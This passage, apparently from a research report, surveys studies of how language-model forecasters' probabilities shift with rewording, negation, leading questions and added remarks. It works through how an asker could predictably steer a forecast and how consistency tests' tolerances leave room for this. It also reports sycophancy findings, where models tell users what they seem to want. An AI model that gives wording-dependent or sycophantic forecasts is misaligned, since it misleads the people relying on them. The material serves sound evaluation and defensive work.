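On the threshold questions, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first on the same evidence, because controlling at least 75% means also controlling at least 70%. One possible explanation comes from the third view of consistency checks, on which a question's wording can be evidence. People tend to ask about thresholds near the current value, so a forecaster with little information might infer from "75%" that Russia already held more territory than it had supposed. A forecaster that looked up the current front line wouldn't need to infer this from the wording.

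The study used only ten cases per check and made no allowance for small differences, so its rates are imprecise for every model. None of the models it tested was at the frontier in late 2026. The table below lists its rates with the earlier ones. Most of the differences between rows come from the definitions in the "Counts as a failure" column.

| Test | Forecaster | Cases per check | Counts as a failure | Negation | Paraphrase |
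|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 and 104 | Gap above 20 points | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| Fluri and colleagues | GPT-4 | 175 and 104 | Gap above 20 points | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Paleka and colleagues | o1-mini, platform questions | 200 | Arbitrage metric of 0.01 or more | 58% | 56% |
| Paleka and colleagues | o1-mini, news questions | 300 | Arbitrage metric of 0.01 or more | 52% | 53% |
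| Paleka and colleagues | GPT-4o, events up to 2028 | 300 | Arbitrage metric of 0.01 or more | 49% | 37% |
| Filbry and colleagues | Three models | 10 | Any difference | Mostly above 50% | Mostly above 50% |

Two other studies tested how newer models handle rewording and negation outside forecasting. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models families of logic problems, with the problems in each family differing only in their formulation. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families, but on only 50% of those with stacked negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on about 60% overall. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to a prompt and to its negation, which called for a different answer. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna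 and Claude Sonnet 5, the answer changed only 29% to 63% of the time.

Both results suggest where an asker might look for a large wording gap, though neither is a failure rate for forecasts. "Is it false that 30 June 2027 will end without any paying passenger having ridden the Eastmere tram?" is equivalent to the original tram question but stacks two negations. A reader would probably find the wording suspicious, which makes it less useful to an asker who has to publish the question along with the answer.

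### Wording and chance

A failed paraphrase check might have nothing to do with the paraphrase, because a model's answers also vary from run to run.

Chance alone can produce a large gap between a forecaster's answers if an asker tries often enough. Suppose the answers to one question are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, two answers will then differ by 3.4 points, the highest and lowest of four by 6.2 points, and the highest and lowest of fifty by 13.5 points, even if the wording never changes. Using the median of five runs for each answer would reduce the gap among fifty to about 7 points.

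Fluri and colleagues checked for this by repeating their paraphrase test with four identical copies of each question instead of four wordings. They kept everything else the same, including the use of medians. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about 6% of the questions had a gap above 20 points, compared with 30.8% when the wording changed. Chance therefore explains less than a fifth of the large gaps. This result is specific to an old model and to large gaps, and chance may explain a greater share of the small ones.

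Andrews and Sarkar found even less randomness in a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B. They asked it every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging the five answers made the model only slightly more coherent because they varied so little. The remaining incoherence was a stable feature of how it answered each question. An asker could exploit that more reliably than noise, because anyone who checked a favourable answer would get the same one. Answers may vary more on political questions than on questions about stock returns, where the model can base its answer on a fixed list of numbers.

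The inconsistency rates in the other studies reflect both wording and chance, in unknown proportions. Filbry and colleagues counted even small differences as failures and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often answered in multiples of 5%, so a tiny change in the underlying judgment could move the answer from 60% to 65%, which a strict count would treat as a failure. Rounding of this size can't explain answers of 35% and 88% to a question and its opposite.

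Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same prompts five times and found that the answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. The arbitrage metric suits this pattern fairly well because it tolerates larger differences near 50%.

### One conversation or several

The evidence suggests that models can apply the rules of probability, so a lack of that ability probably doesn't explain their inconsistency. When Filbry and colleagues asked the linked questions one after another in a single chat, so that the model could see its earlier answers, failures became much rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the checks, and Gemma 4 failed only one of 30.

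Andrews and Sarkar found the same with stock returns. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one request, its arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. Asking about two less closely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone, so the benefit seems to come from a clear relation between the questions, not just from asking more of them at once.

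Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the elementary rules but don't carry a common set of beliefs from one conversation to the next, which fits both sets of results. This offers limited reassurance, because when its first answer is already in the conversation, a model needs only subtraction to make the second one match. The Eastmere department and the residents' group could each get a coherent pair of answers in their own conversations and still have forecasts 12 points apart.

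This pattern could arise because a forecaster treats wording as a clue, or because it makes a fresh and slightly different estimate in each conversation. The stock-return test supports the second explanation, at least for stock returns, because a program generated all the questions from the same template, and asking for the probability that a return "does not fall" in some range gives no plausible hint about where it will fall.

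Irrelevant remarks can also make forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention that they had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some raised its arbitrage profit about tenfold. The same note accompanied all 14 questions about a stock, so even if the model had taken it as evidence about the market, it could have adjusted its answers and kept them consistent with one another.

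### People on the same checks

People's probabilities aren't perfectly consistent either, so judging the models fairly requires comparing them with people. Zhu and Griffiths made that comparison by giving language models a kind of test that psychologists had already used on people. They chose 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, economics and technology. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 for the probability of each event alone and of several combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should always give zero. One of these sums, from the AndOr check, adds two answers and subtracts two. Another, from the But check, adds two and subtracts one.

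In the human data, from an experiment published in 2020, the first sum averaged about zero and the second was clearly positive. More generally, the total was too high when more answers were added than subtracted, and the error doubled when the surplus was two answers instead of one. All four language models showed the same pattern. In both model families, the larger model came closer to zero, but no model reached it.

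One theory that explains the pattern is the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person estimates a probability by imagining a number of cases, N, and counting how often the event happens. Because a small sample is unreliable, the person also mixes in a prior expectation, which has the same effect as adding β imagined successes and β imagined failures. If the event's probability in the person's mind is θ, the average answer is

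(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

This pulls every answer towards 50%. Suppose N = 10 and β = 1, and a resident of Eastmere thinks there is a 40% chance that the first paying passenger will travel by the end of May and an 18% chance that it will happen in June. On average, the resident will report 41.7% and 23.3%, which add up to 65%. The underlying probability for the whole period is 58%, but the resident will on average report 56.7% when asked about it directly. The parts exceed the whole by 8.3 points, or β/(N + 2β), because each answer includes an upward adjustment of that size, and adding the two parts counts it twice.

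The negation check doesn't detect this. The resident's answers for the tram carrying a passenger and not carrying one average 56.7% and 43.3%, which sum to 100% because one falls as much as the other rises. The theory therefore agrees with Tversky and Koehler's finding that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to one, while their probabilities for the event's parts can sum to more than their probability for the whole event.

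The human result on negation can't be compared directly with the failure rates of around 50% for o1-mini and GPT-4o. The human result is an average, in which totals of 90% and 110% cancel out, while the models' failure rates count both as mistakes. The Bayesian Sampler predicts that a person's individual answers will scatter, most of all near 50%, so many single pairs would miss 100% even though the average didn't. On this evidence, the early models and ordinary people were inconsistent in similar ways, but we can't tell which were worse.

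The comparison also doesn't cover superforecasters, whose accuracy the best AI systems now match. Superforecasters may well be more coherent than the participants in a psychology experiment, since they regularly work with probabilities and can check their estimates for consistency.

A human expert can also remember earlier answers, an advantage that failure rates don't measure. If the transport department and the residents' group consulted the same superforecaster a week apart, the superforecaster would recognise the question and remember the first answer. A language model that starts a new conversation for each client has no such memory unless its operator provides one. Its two forecasts are more like those of two equally skilled experts who never speak to each other, and we wouldn't expect those to match exactly.

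## Whether an asker can choose the direction in which wording moves a forecast

The Eastmere transport department benefits most from a 12-point gap between two wordings if it can predict which wording will give the higher figure. If a forecaster's answers vary randomly with wording, a new wording is as likely to hurt the department as to help it. But if the answers rise whenever a question names the outcome the department wants, the department can raise the forecast on any question by naming that outcome.

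Suppose the department wants forecasts for 20 building projects and can ask about each only once. If rewording shifts each forecast by a random amount with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of the 20 will typically shift by 6/√20, or about 1.3 points, and the department can't predict which way. A wording that reliably adds 5 points to each forecast raises the average by 5 points. Random shifts still help an asker who can try many wordings and publish the most favorable result, but a public log of every query would reveal the search. The log wouldn't reveal steering by an asker who knows the direction in advance, because they need only one query per project.

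Paraphrase and negation checks count a shift in either direction as the same mistake, so their failure rates don't show whether an asker can choose the direction. When Filbry and colleagues reworded their question about India and Pakistan, Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast rose and the other two models' forecasts fell. Someone who had learned from Gemini that the rewording raised the forecast would have got the opposite result with the other two.

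### Asking about success or about failure

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, July 2026) provides the most direct evidence that wording can move a forecast in a predictable direction. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, without statistics, about everyday life, study, work projects, business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. They asked each model for the probability that the student would pass and, in a separate request, for the probability that the student would not. They repeated each question five or ten times.

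Their measure is the skew, the signed amount by which the two answers together exceed 100%. If a forecaster gives success a% and failure b%, then

skew = a + b − 100 = a − (100 − b).

In the second form, the skew is the number of percentage points an asker gains by asking about success instead of failure. Asking about success gives a chance of success of a%, while asking about failure implies one of (100 − b)%. Suppose the forecaster gives the Eastmere tram a 58% chance of carrying a passenger by 30 June and a 52% chance of not doing so. The second answer implies a 48% chance of success, so the skew is +10. The department can publish the first figure and the residents' group the second, and each can say that the forecaster gives its side a better than even chance of being right.

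All 16 models had a statistically significant skew. The last column of the table estimates how often an asker who knew only a model's average skew would guess the direction correctly, assuming that the skews of individual scenarios are normally distributed.

| Model | Average skew | Standard deviation across scenarios | Scenarios with a skew in that direction (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | 11.9 | 92% |
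| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | 10.4 | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 8.8 | 93% |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | 10.6 | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | 8.8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | 7.8 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 7.0 | 92% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | 10.0 | 83% |
| Mistral Small | +9.6 | 11.8 | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +6.3 | 7.6 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 11.7 | 70% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | 7.2 | 76% |
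| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | 8.0 | 73% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | 8.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 6.4 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 6.8 | 87% |

For most of these models, the direction is predictable enough to exploit, though not certain on any one question. GPT-5.4, for example, has an average skew of +10, but it gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, a skew of −8.

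A positive skew is better understood as a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models with a positive skew optimistic and the other two pessimistic, but the skew doesn't measure optimism. A forecaster that gives success 70% and failure 30% when the evidence supports 50% is too optimistic, and its skew is zero. Among the six models whose averages they published, GPT-5.4 gave success an average of 54.2% and failure 55.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them 49.8% and 56.4%. Both models count as optimistic even though they rated failure more likely than success.

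That suggests that an asker who wants an outcome to look likely can name that outcome when the skew is positive, or name the opposite outcome and subtract the answer from 100 when the skew is negative. A department using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do better to ask for the chance that no passenger rides.

### Where the tilt comes from and what reduces it

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which are trained to predict text, with their chat versions, which are post-trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. For example, the skew went from +0.4 to −15.5 in Qwen3-4B and from −33.7 to +7.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. It rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 in the one Mistral pair.

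They conclude that post-training sets the sign of the skew. It pushed the skew in a consistent direction within the Qwen and Llama families, but it changed the sign in only six of the 11 pairs, and one of those, Qwen3-14B, ended at −0.1. Some base models also often failed to answer in the required format, so their starting values are uncertain.

If post-training matters this much, a new release of a model could reverse the asker's rule. The asker would then have to measure the skew again, which would not be necessary with a committed forecaster. Still, 60 pairs of questions are enough to estimate the average to within about 2 or 3 points.

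A given model's skew kept the same direction when the sampling temperature or the level of detail in the instructions changed. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or as a close friend moved the answers by less than 2 points, so a tendency to please the user probably doesn't explain the skew. The size of the skew varied by subject. GPT-5.4's was +6.3 on academic scenarios, +11.0 on public policy and +13.7 on work projects. It also varied by language for some models. Mistral Small's was +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese, although the average across 17 models stayed between +6.5 and +8.1 in all six languages compared.

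An asker can't assume that wording moves answers to other kinds of request in the same direction as it moves forecasts. In a ten-scenario pilot, Cho and Koshiyama also asked how strongly the models would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. GPT-5.4's two recommendation scores added up to 37.4 points less than 100, while its probabilities added up to 10.0 points more than 100.

The skew vanished on 15 further items in which the scenario supplied the answer, either by stating a rate, such as an admissions rate of 25%, or by describing something calculable, such as the roll of a fair die. All the models gave the right figure for both outcomes. This was an easy test because it required no judgement. A forecaster that learned that 40% of similar tram lines opened on time would still have to decide how similar Eastmere's was, and the skew could return at that step. Even so, an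 asker probably has most to gain on questions for which nobody has useful statistics.

Warning the model helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as only about a third of its 10-point skew. The comparison is rough because the skew depends on the sum of the model's estimates for success and failure. The skew would fall by 7.2 points if both estimates fell by 3.6, but it wouldn't change if the estimate for success fell and the estimate for failure rose by the same amount. The warning was also about optimism, whereas the model tended to overestimate both outcomes.

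OptimismBench is limited as evidence about forecasting because its scenarios are invented, the models couldn't search for information as a working forecaster would, and developers have since released stronger models than any tested. But the experimenters chose the wordings, so the models had no good reason to treat "passes" or "does not pass" as evidence about the student.

### Adding a sentence to the question

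Adding text moved estimates more than naming the opposite outcome did. Cho and Koshiyama appended one favourable or unfavourable sentence to each scenario. The gap between estimates for the two versions averaged 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10.

Much of that movement was probably justified. One pair of sentences gave a company's founder either ten years of experience in the industry or no experience of start-ups, and a good forecaster should care which is true. Another said that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Someone who adds facts like these is choosing the evidence, so the gap of 20 points or more does not measure steering by wording. Readers can check for such additions if the full prompt is public.

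Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, separated the evidence from the way it was presented. Models read a description of an everyday scene and gave the probability of a further statement about it. They then read one sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. Across 15 combinations of model and settings, including versions of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the sentence moved the forecast by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction, so forecasts made after a strengthening sentence and after a weakening one differed by an average of 32 to 58 points.

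Jhang also presented the same sentences both as something the model had learned and as something that someone had said. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the "someone said" version moved the forecast 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Discounting an anonymous report is sensible, but it lets an asker predictably gain a few points by presenting a rumour about the tram's safety certificate as a fact. This works only if neither the forecaster nor the reader checks the claim.

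Even real evidence doesn't always move a forecast in the direction the asker expects. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on series of scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome grew stronger or weaker in steps, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, the forecasts moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the comparisons.

Adding irrelevant remarks would be a clearer case of steering, because a rational forecaster should ignore them. Most of the seven notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to their stock-return questions were irrelevant. One mentioned a phone battery at 70%. In another, the asker admitted knowing little about forecasting but added that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Others mentioned a love of gambling, savings invested in the company, or feelings of fear or optimism. The notes about gut feeling and optimism raised GPT-OSS-120B's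 incoherence most, but even the one about the phone battery raised it significantly.

These results show that the notes disturbed the forecasts, but they don't show that forecasts moved towards 70% or in any other direction. Andrews and Sarkar reported the arbitrage profit, which doesn't indicate the direction of a shift. It can also rise a lot when each forecast shifts very little. Suppose a forecaster starts out coherent and the note pulls every answer 5% of the way towards 70%. The probabilities of the four possible ranges for the next day's return would then sum to 109% instead of 100%. A trader betting equally against all four would make 0.09/4, or 0.0225 per unit staked, which is about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual arbitrage profit. The same pull would raise a 58% forecast for the tram to only 58.6%.

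A note can also shift a forecast without making the answers incoherent. If it raised the tram's forecast chance of success from 58% to 65% and lowered its chance of failure from 42% to 35%, the arbitrage profit would be zero, and the department would have gained 7 points.

A signed test needs at least two versions of the note, such as a battery at 20% and a battery at 80%. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a suitable design for numerical estimates. Each model sees a high or a low number, which the prompt attributes either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. The anchoring index is

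(ln estimate after the high number − ln estimate after the low number) / (ln high number − ln low number).

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as much as the number did. If random numbers of 20 and 80 led to estimates of 40 and 44, the index would be about 0.07. The index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers measures how well the model distinguishes information from noise.

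*Anchors in the Machine* (2025), an earlier study of six small, weaker language models, found that higher anchor numbers generally raised estimates, as expected. The size of the effect varied widely, and Llama-2-7b's estimates sometimes moved in the opposite direction. An asker could probably steer a forecast most easily when the forecaster is unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them.

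### Leading questions in law, medicine and finance

A leading question suggests its own answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such suggestions affect models' answers, using legal, medical and financial cases with four possible answers. In one legal case, a customer wanted to sue a national chain after its local shop had closed. The right category was "courts", and a leading question might suggest that or a wrong category such as "consumer". The table gives the accuracy of nine open models when the question suggested the right answer and when it suggested a wrong one.

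| Model | Question suggests the right answer | Question suggests a wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
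| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |

All nine models moved towards the suggested answer, so an asker would know the direction in advance. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The effect shrank sharply with size in every family, so it is a poor guide to a forecaster built on a much larger model in late 2026. These models also had to answer without reasoning first. Most of the effect came from the suggestion in the question. When Kim and colleagues left the question neutral and added only a slanted premise, the difference between right and wrong premises was 3 to 8 points.

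In medicine, reversing the question had a modest effect on models' conclusions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by giving them abstracts of clinical trials and asking 6,614 pairs of questions such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" Opposite questions led to the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the positive question was asked twice. Framing therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points that arose with identical wording.

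The difference grew to 7.7 points in four-turn conversations, in which the patient also mentioned a friend's experience and then announced a decision. Someone who has a long conversation may therefore have more influence than someone who asks a single question. But Yun and colleagues counted disagreements but not their direction, so their rates don't show that hopeful questions got more hopeful answers.

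How a user expresses an opinion can also affect the reply. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared questions with statements that made the same claim, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other models scored the replies for sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", and both produced more than a plain statement. A forecasting template such as Metaculus's already asks for a probability in answer to a question, which should reduce sycophancy, but the residents' group could still write in the background paragraph that it is convinced the tram will be late. The study's topics, such as hobbies and relationships, have no clear factual answer, so sycophancy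 may be weaker on questions that will resolve.

### Negated proposals and yes-or-no answers

Studies of moral judgment show that the same change of wording can move different models' answers in different directions. Elkins and Chun measured how often models agreed with "They should" do something and with "They should not". The sum of the two percentages minus 100, which works like the skew, was −54 for four small open models, −8 for American commercial models and +16 for Chinese ones.

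One dilemma concerned a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably sheltered both terrorists and civilians. Changing "should" to "should not" raised the American models' apparent endorsement of firing from 50% to 88% and lowered the Chinese models' from 48% to 25%, counting disagreement with "should not" as endorsement. An asker who expected the change to move both groups in the same direction would have steered one group's answers the wrong way.

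Models also differ in whether they favour the word "yes" or the word "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Earlier tests had added phrases such as "don't you agree", after which a "yes" can mean agreement or disagreement. Braun used a larger set of 37,975 question variations, mostly about legal texts, and found a bias towards "no" in English, the reverse of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

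Reversing a question can show whether a model's answers reflect a preference for a word or a high or low standard of evidence. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether using a tool was a wise choice and, in other versions, whether it was a mistake. A model that requires strong evidence before it recommends acting is cautious under both wordings, while one that just tends to answer "no" is cautious under the first and rash under the second. Of 16 models, four owed most of their caution to a preference for "no", and the other 12 remained cautious after the researchers corrected for that preference. In a forecaster, the part that reverses with the question corresponds to the skew and the part that stays corresponds to a slant, so an asker can exploit only the skew by rewording.

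In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first and which label stood for each answer. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their order. Several of the newest models showed almost no change when Huang only reversed the question, but the full design, which separated these influences, showed that they still favoured one kind of verdict. Asking the models to reason changed these biases but didn't remove them.

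Most of this should matter less for forecasts, because a forecaster gives a number instead of answering "yes" or "no" or choosing from an ordered list. The models Huang tested also gave more dependable judgments when they wrote freely and another model recorded their decision. But OptimismBench shows that the question itself can still influence a numerical answer. Most of the models it tested gave numbers that overrated the outcome named in the question, even though those Braun tested leaned towards "no".

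### Leading wording on real forecasting questions

No published study seems to report which way forecasts move when real forecasting questions are deliberately worded to sound hopeful or doubtful. The 12-point effect of "long-delayed" and "finally" in the Eastmere example is invented, and the size of the real effect on a leading forecaster is unknown.

The nearest experiment changed the news supplied with a question rather than its wording. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models, all since superseded, 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, first alone and then with up to ten news snippets. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, one model correctly answered No with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it answered Yes with 65% confidence. An asker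 who could choose the headlines could probably have predicted the direction of that forecast. The effect on accuracy varied by subject, with news raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on financial questions from 40% to 68% and lowering it on entertainment questions from 64% to 44%.

Another of Karkar and Chopra's examples shows how wording could affect a forecast through search. They retrieved the news snippets by searching for the text of each question. One question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered Yes. The search returned mostly articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered No when given them. Spelling out the name would probably have prevented the mistake. An asker who knew what each version would retrieve could have worded the question to get either answer, but they would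 have needed a trial search to find out, and the results may change from week to week.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. A tester could write a hopeful and a doubtful version of each question, attach identical resolution criteria, ask the two separately and subtract one forecast from the other. If these differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 90 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points. The questions wouldn't have to resolve first, but the tester would have to record in advance which version should get the higher forecast, because otherwise a random difference could be mistaken for successful steering.

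## How much room remains after a forecaster passes

A forecaster can pass every paraphrase check its operator runs and still have a wording gap, because the checks ignore small differences and cover only the wordings that someone tried. A failure rate also describes typical wordings, but someone trying to steer a forecast needs only one wording that works. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) makes this distinction for researchers who label text with language models, calling hacking feasible if at least one plausible combination of model, prompt wording and settings produces the desired wrong conclusion. By that standard, a low average failure rate gives the Eastmere residents' group little protection against a transport department that is willing to try many wordings.

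### What the tolerance lets through

Paleka and colleagues pass a pair of answers when the arbitrage metric is below 0.01. For answers a and b to two equivalent questions, the metric is

V(a, b) = −2 log( √(ab) + √[(1 − a)(1 − b)] ).

From this we can calculate which answers pass:

| Answer to one wording | Lowest answer to another that passes | Highest answer that passes | Increase in the odds at the highest |
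|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 40.1% | 59.9% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 1.8 times |
| 1% | Almost 0% | 3.9% | 4 times |

In the first row, the department could publish 58% and the residents' group 48.1%. The department would then say that the tram will probably open on time, the residents' group would say that it probably won't, and the forecaster would still pass.

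As forecasts approach zero, the room shrinks in percentage points but grows in relative terms. If the question were whether a tram will derail in its first year, a forecaster could answer both 1% and nearly 4% and still pass. Multiplying those figures by the cost of an accident would give expected losses that differ by a factor of almost four.

Small differences can also add up if a tester paraphrases a question, then paraphrases the paraphrase, and compares each answer only with the one before. Answers of 50%, 59.9%, 69.4% and 78.1% would pass at every step, and eight steps could move the forecast from 50% to almost 100%. Comparing the first and fourth answers directly gives a metric of about 0.09, nine times the limit.

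The tester can prevent this drift by comparing every pair, which takes six comparisons for four wordings and 1,225 for fifty. These need no extra forecasts, only arithmetic. Paleka and colleagues also give a version of the metric for n wordings at once:

V = −n log(G + H),

where G is the geometric mean of the answers and H is the geometric mean of one minus each answer. The four answers in the chain score about 0.10. This version is stricter about a single odd answer than the pairwise test. If 49 wordings got 50% and one got something higher, the odd one could reach only about 57% before the set exceeded 0.01.

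An operator could lower the limit. Near 50% the metric is roughly the square of the gap, so halving the permitted gap from 10 points to 5 means cutting the limit from 0.01 to 0.0025. Random variation makes this difficult. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, twice ran a small forecaster that reads news articles on the same 500 questions, taking the median of five samples each time. The two runs differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 50% from one run to the other. If those differences were normally distributed, about 18% would exceed 10 points and about half would exceed 5, so a test with a 5-point tolerance would mostly detect noise. A less variable forecaster, or more runs per wording, would allow a tighter limit.

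### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a tester draws 300 paraphrases of the tram question at random and none fails. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such paraphrases fail.

The department could still find a wording that fails if it tries 100 of its own. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That rate is close to the worst case that the test leaves open, and the true rate may be much lower. A tester who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after 300 passes, put the department's chance of finding at least one failure at 25%.

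To be 95% confident that an asker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of finding a failure, the tester needs about 5,840 random tests without a failure, or about 58 for every wording the asker might try. At the $8 that Scott Alexander paid for one FutureSearch answer, the tests would cost about $47,000, while the asker's search would cost $800.

Most tests try one or a few wordings of many questions, rather than 300 wordings of one question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, compared 262 prompts with one accepted paraphrase of each. It treats the result as evidence of robustness to those rewrites but warns that the result "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect".

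A test of this kind limits the average failure rate across questions, but the failures may be concentrated in a few of them. If a third of the wordings fail on each of 3% of the questions and none fail on the rest, the average rate is 1%. Someone asking one of those bad questions would have a 98% chance of finding a failing wording within ten random tries. The tester would need to try many wordings of the tram question to know whether it was one of them.

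In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single paraphrase can miss. They had a language model reword problems from three benchmarks in about 20 ways each, used another to discard versions whose correct answer had changed, and tested eight open models on the rest. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Pooling the models and benchmarks, they found that they would have caught 30% of the unstable problems with one rewording, 74% with five and 93% with ten.

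Even the 93% is probably too high. The analysis used about 13 rewordings per problem and counted a problem as stable if none of them changed the result, even if a fiftieth would have. It also covered right-or-wrong answers from models smaller than a leading forecaster, and no human checked the models that judged equivalence and correctness. The figures are a reason to distrust a test with one paraphrase per question, but they don't establish how many wordings of a forecasting question would be enough.

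A tester learns more from each wording by recording how far it shifts the forecast as well as whether it fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a similar idea to predict, from a small test, how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. They gave each query a continuous risk score, fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

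Applying the method of Jones and colleagues to wording would give an estimate of the maximum gap instead of a pass. For example, if rewording shifts a forecast by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 100 wordings will gain an asker 7.5 points on average and the best of 10,000 will gain 11.6, so trying a hundred times as many wordings adds only about 4 points. But the shifts may include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. The method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, which may not hold if an asker uses each answer to adjust the next wording.

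### Searching for a wording that fails

Fluri and colleagues also ran a guided version of their 2023 board-rotation test on the chess program Leela. They used a genetic algorithm to look for the largest changes in evaluation, instead of drawing positions at random. The algorithm repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the best results.

| Change in evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Random search | Guided search, three runs |
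|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

By their count, guided search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. This advantage held only for large changes, and guided search found fewer small ones. A random test could therefore give a fair picture of a forecaster's ordinary inconsistency while missing the rare wordings most useful to an asker.

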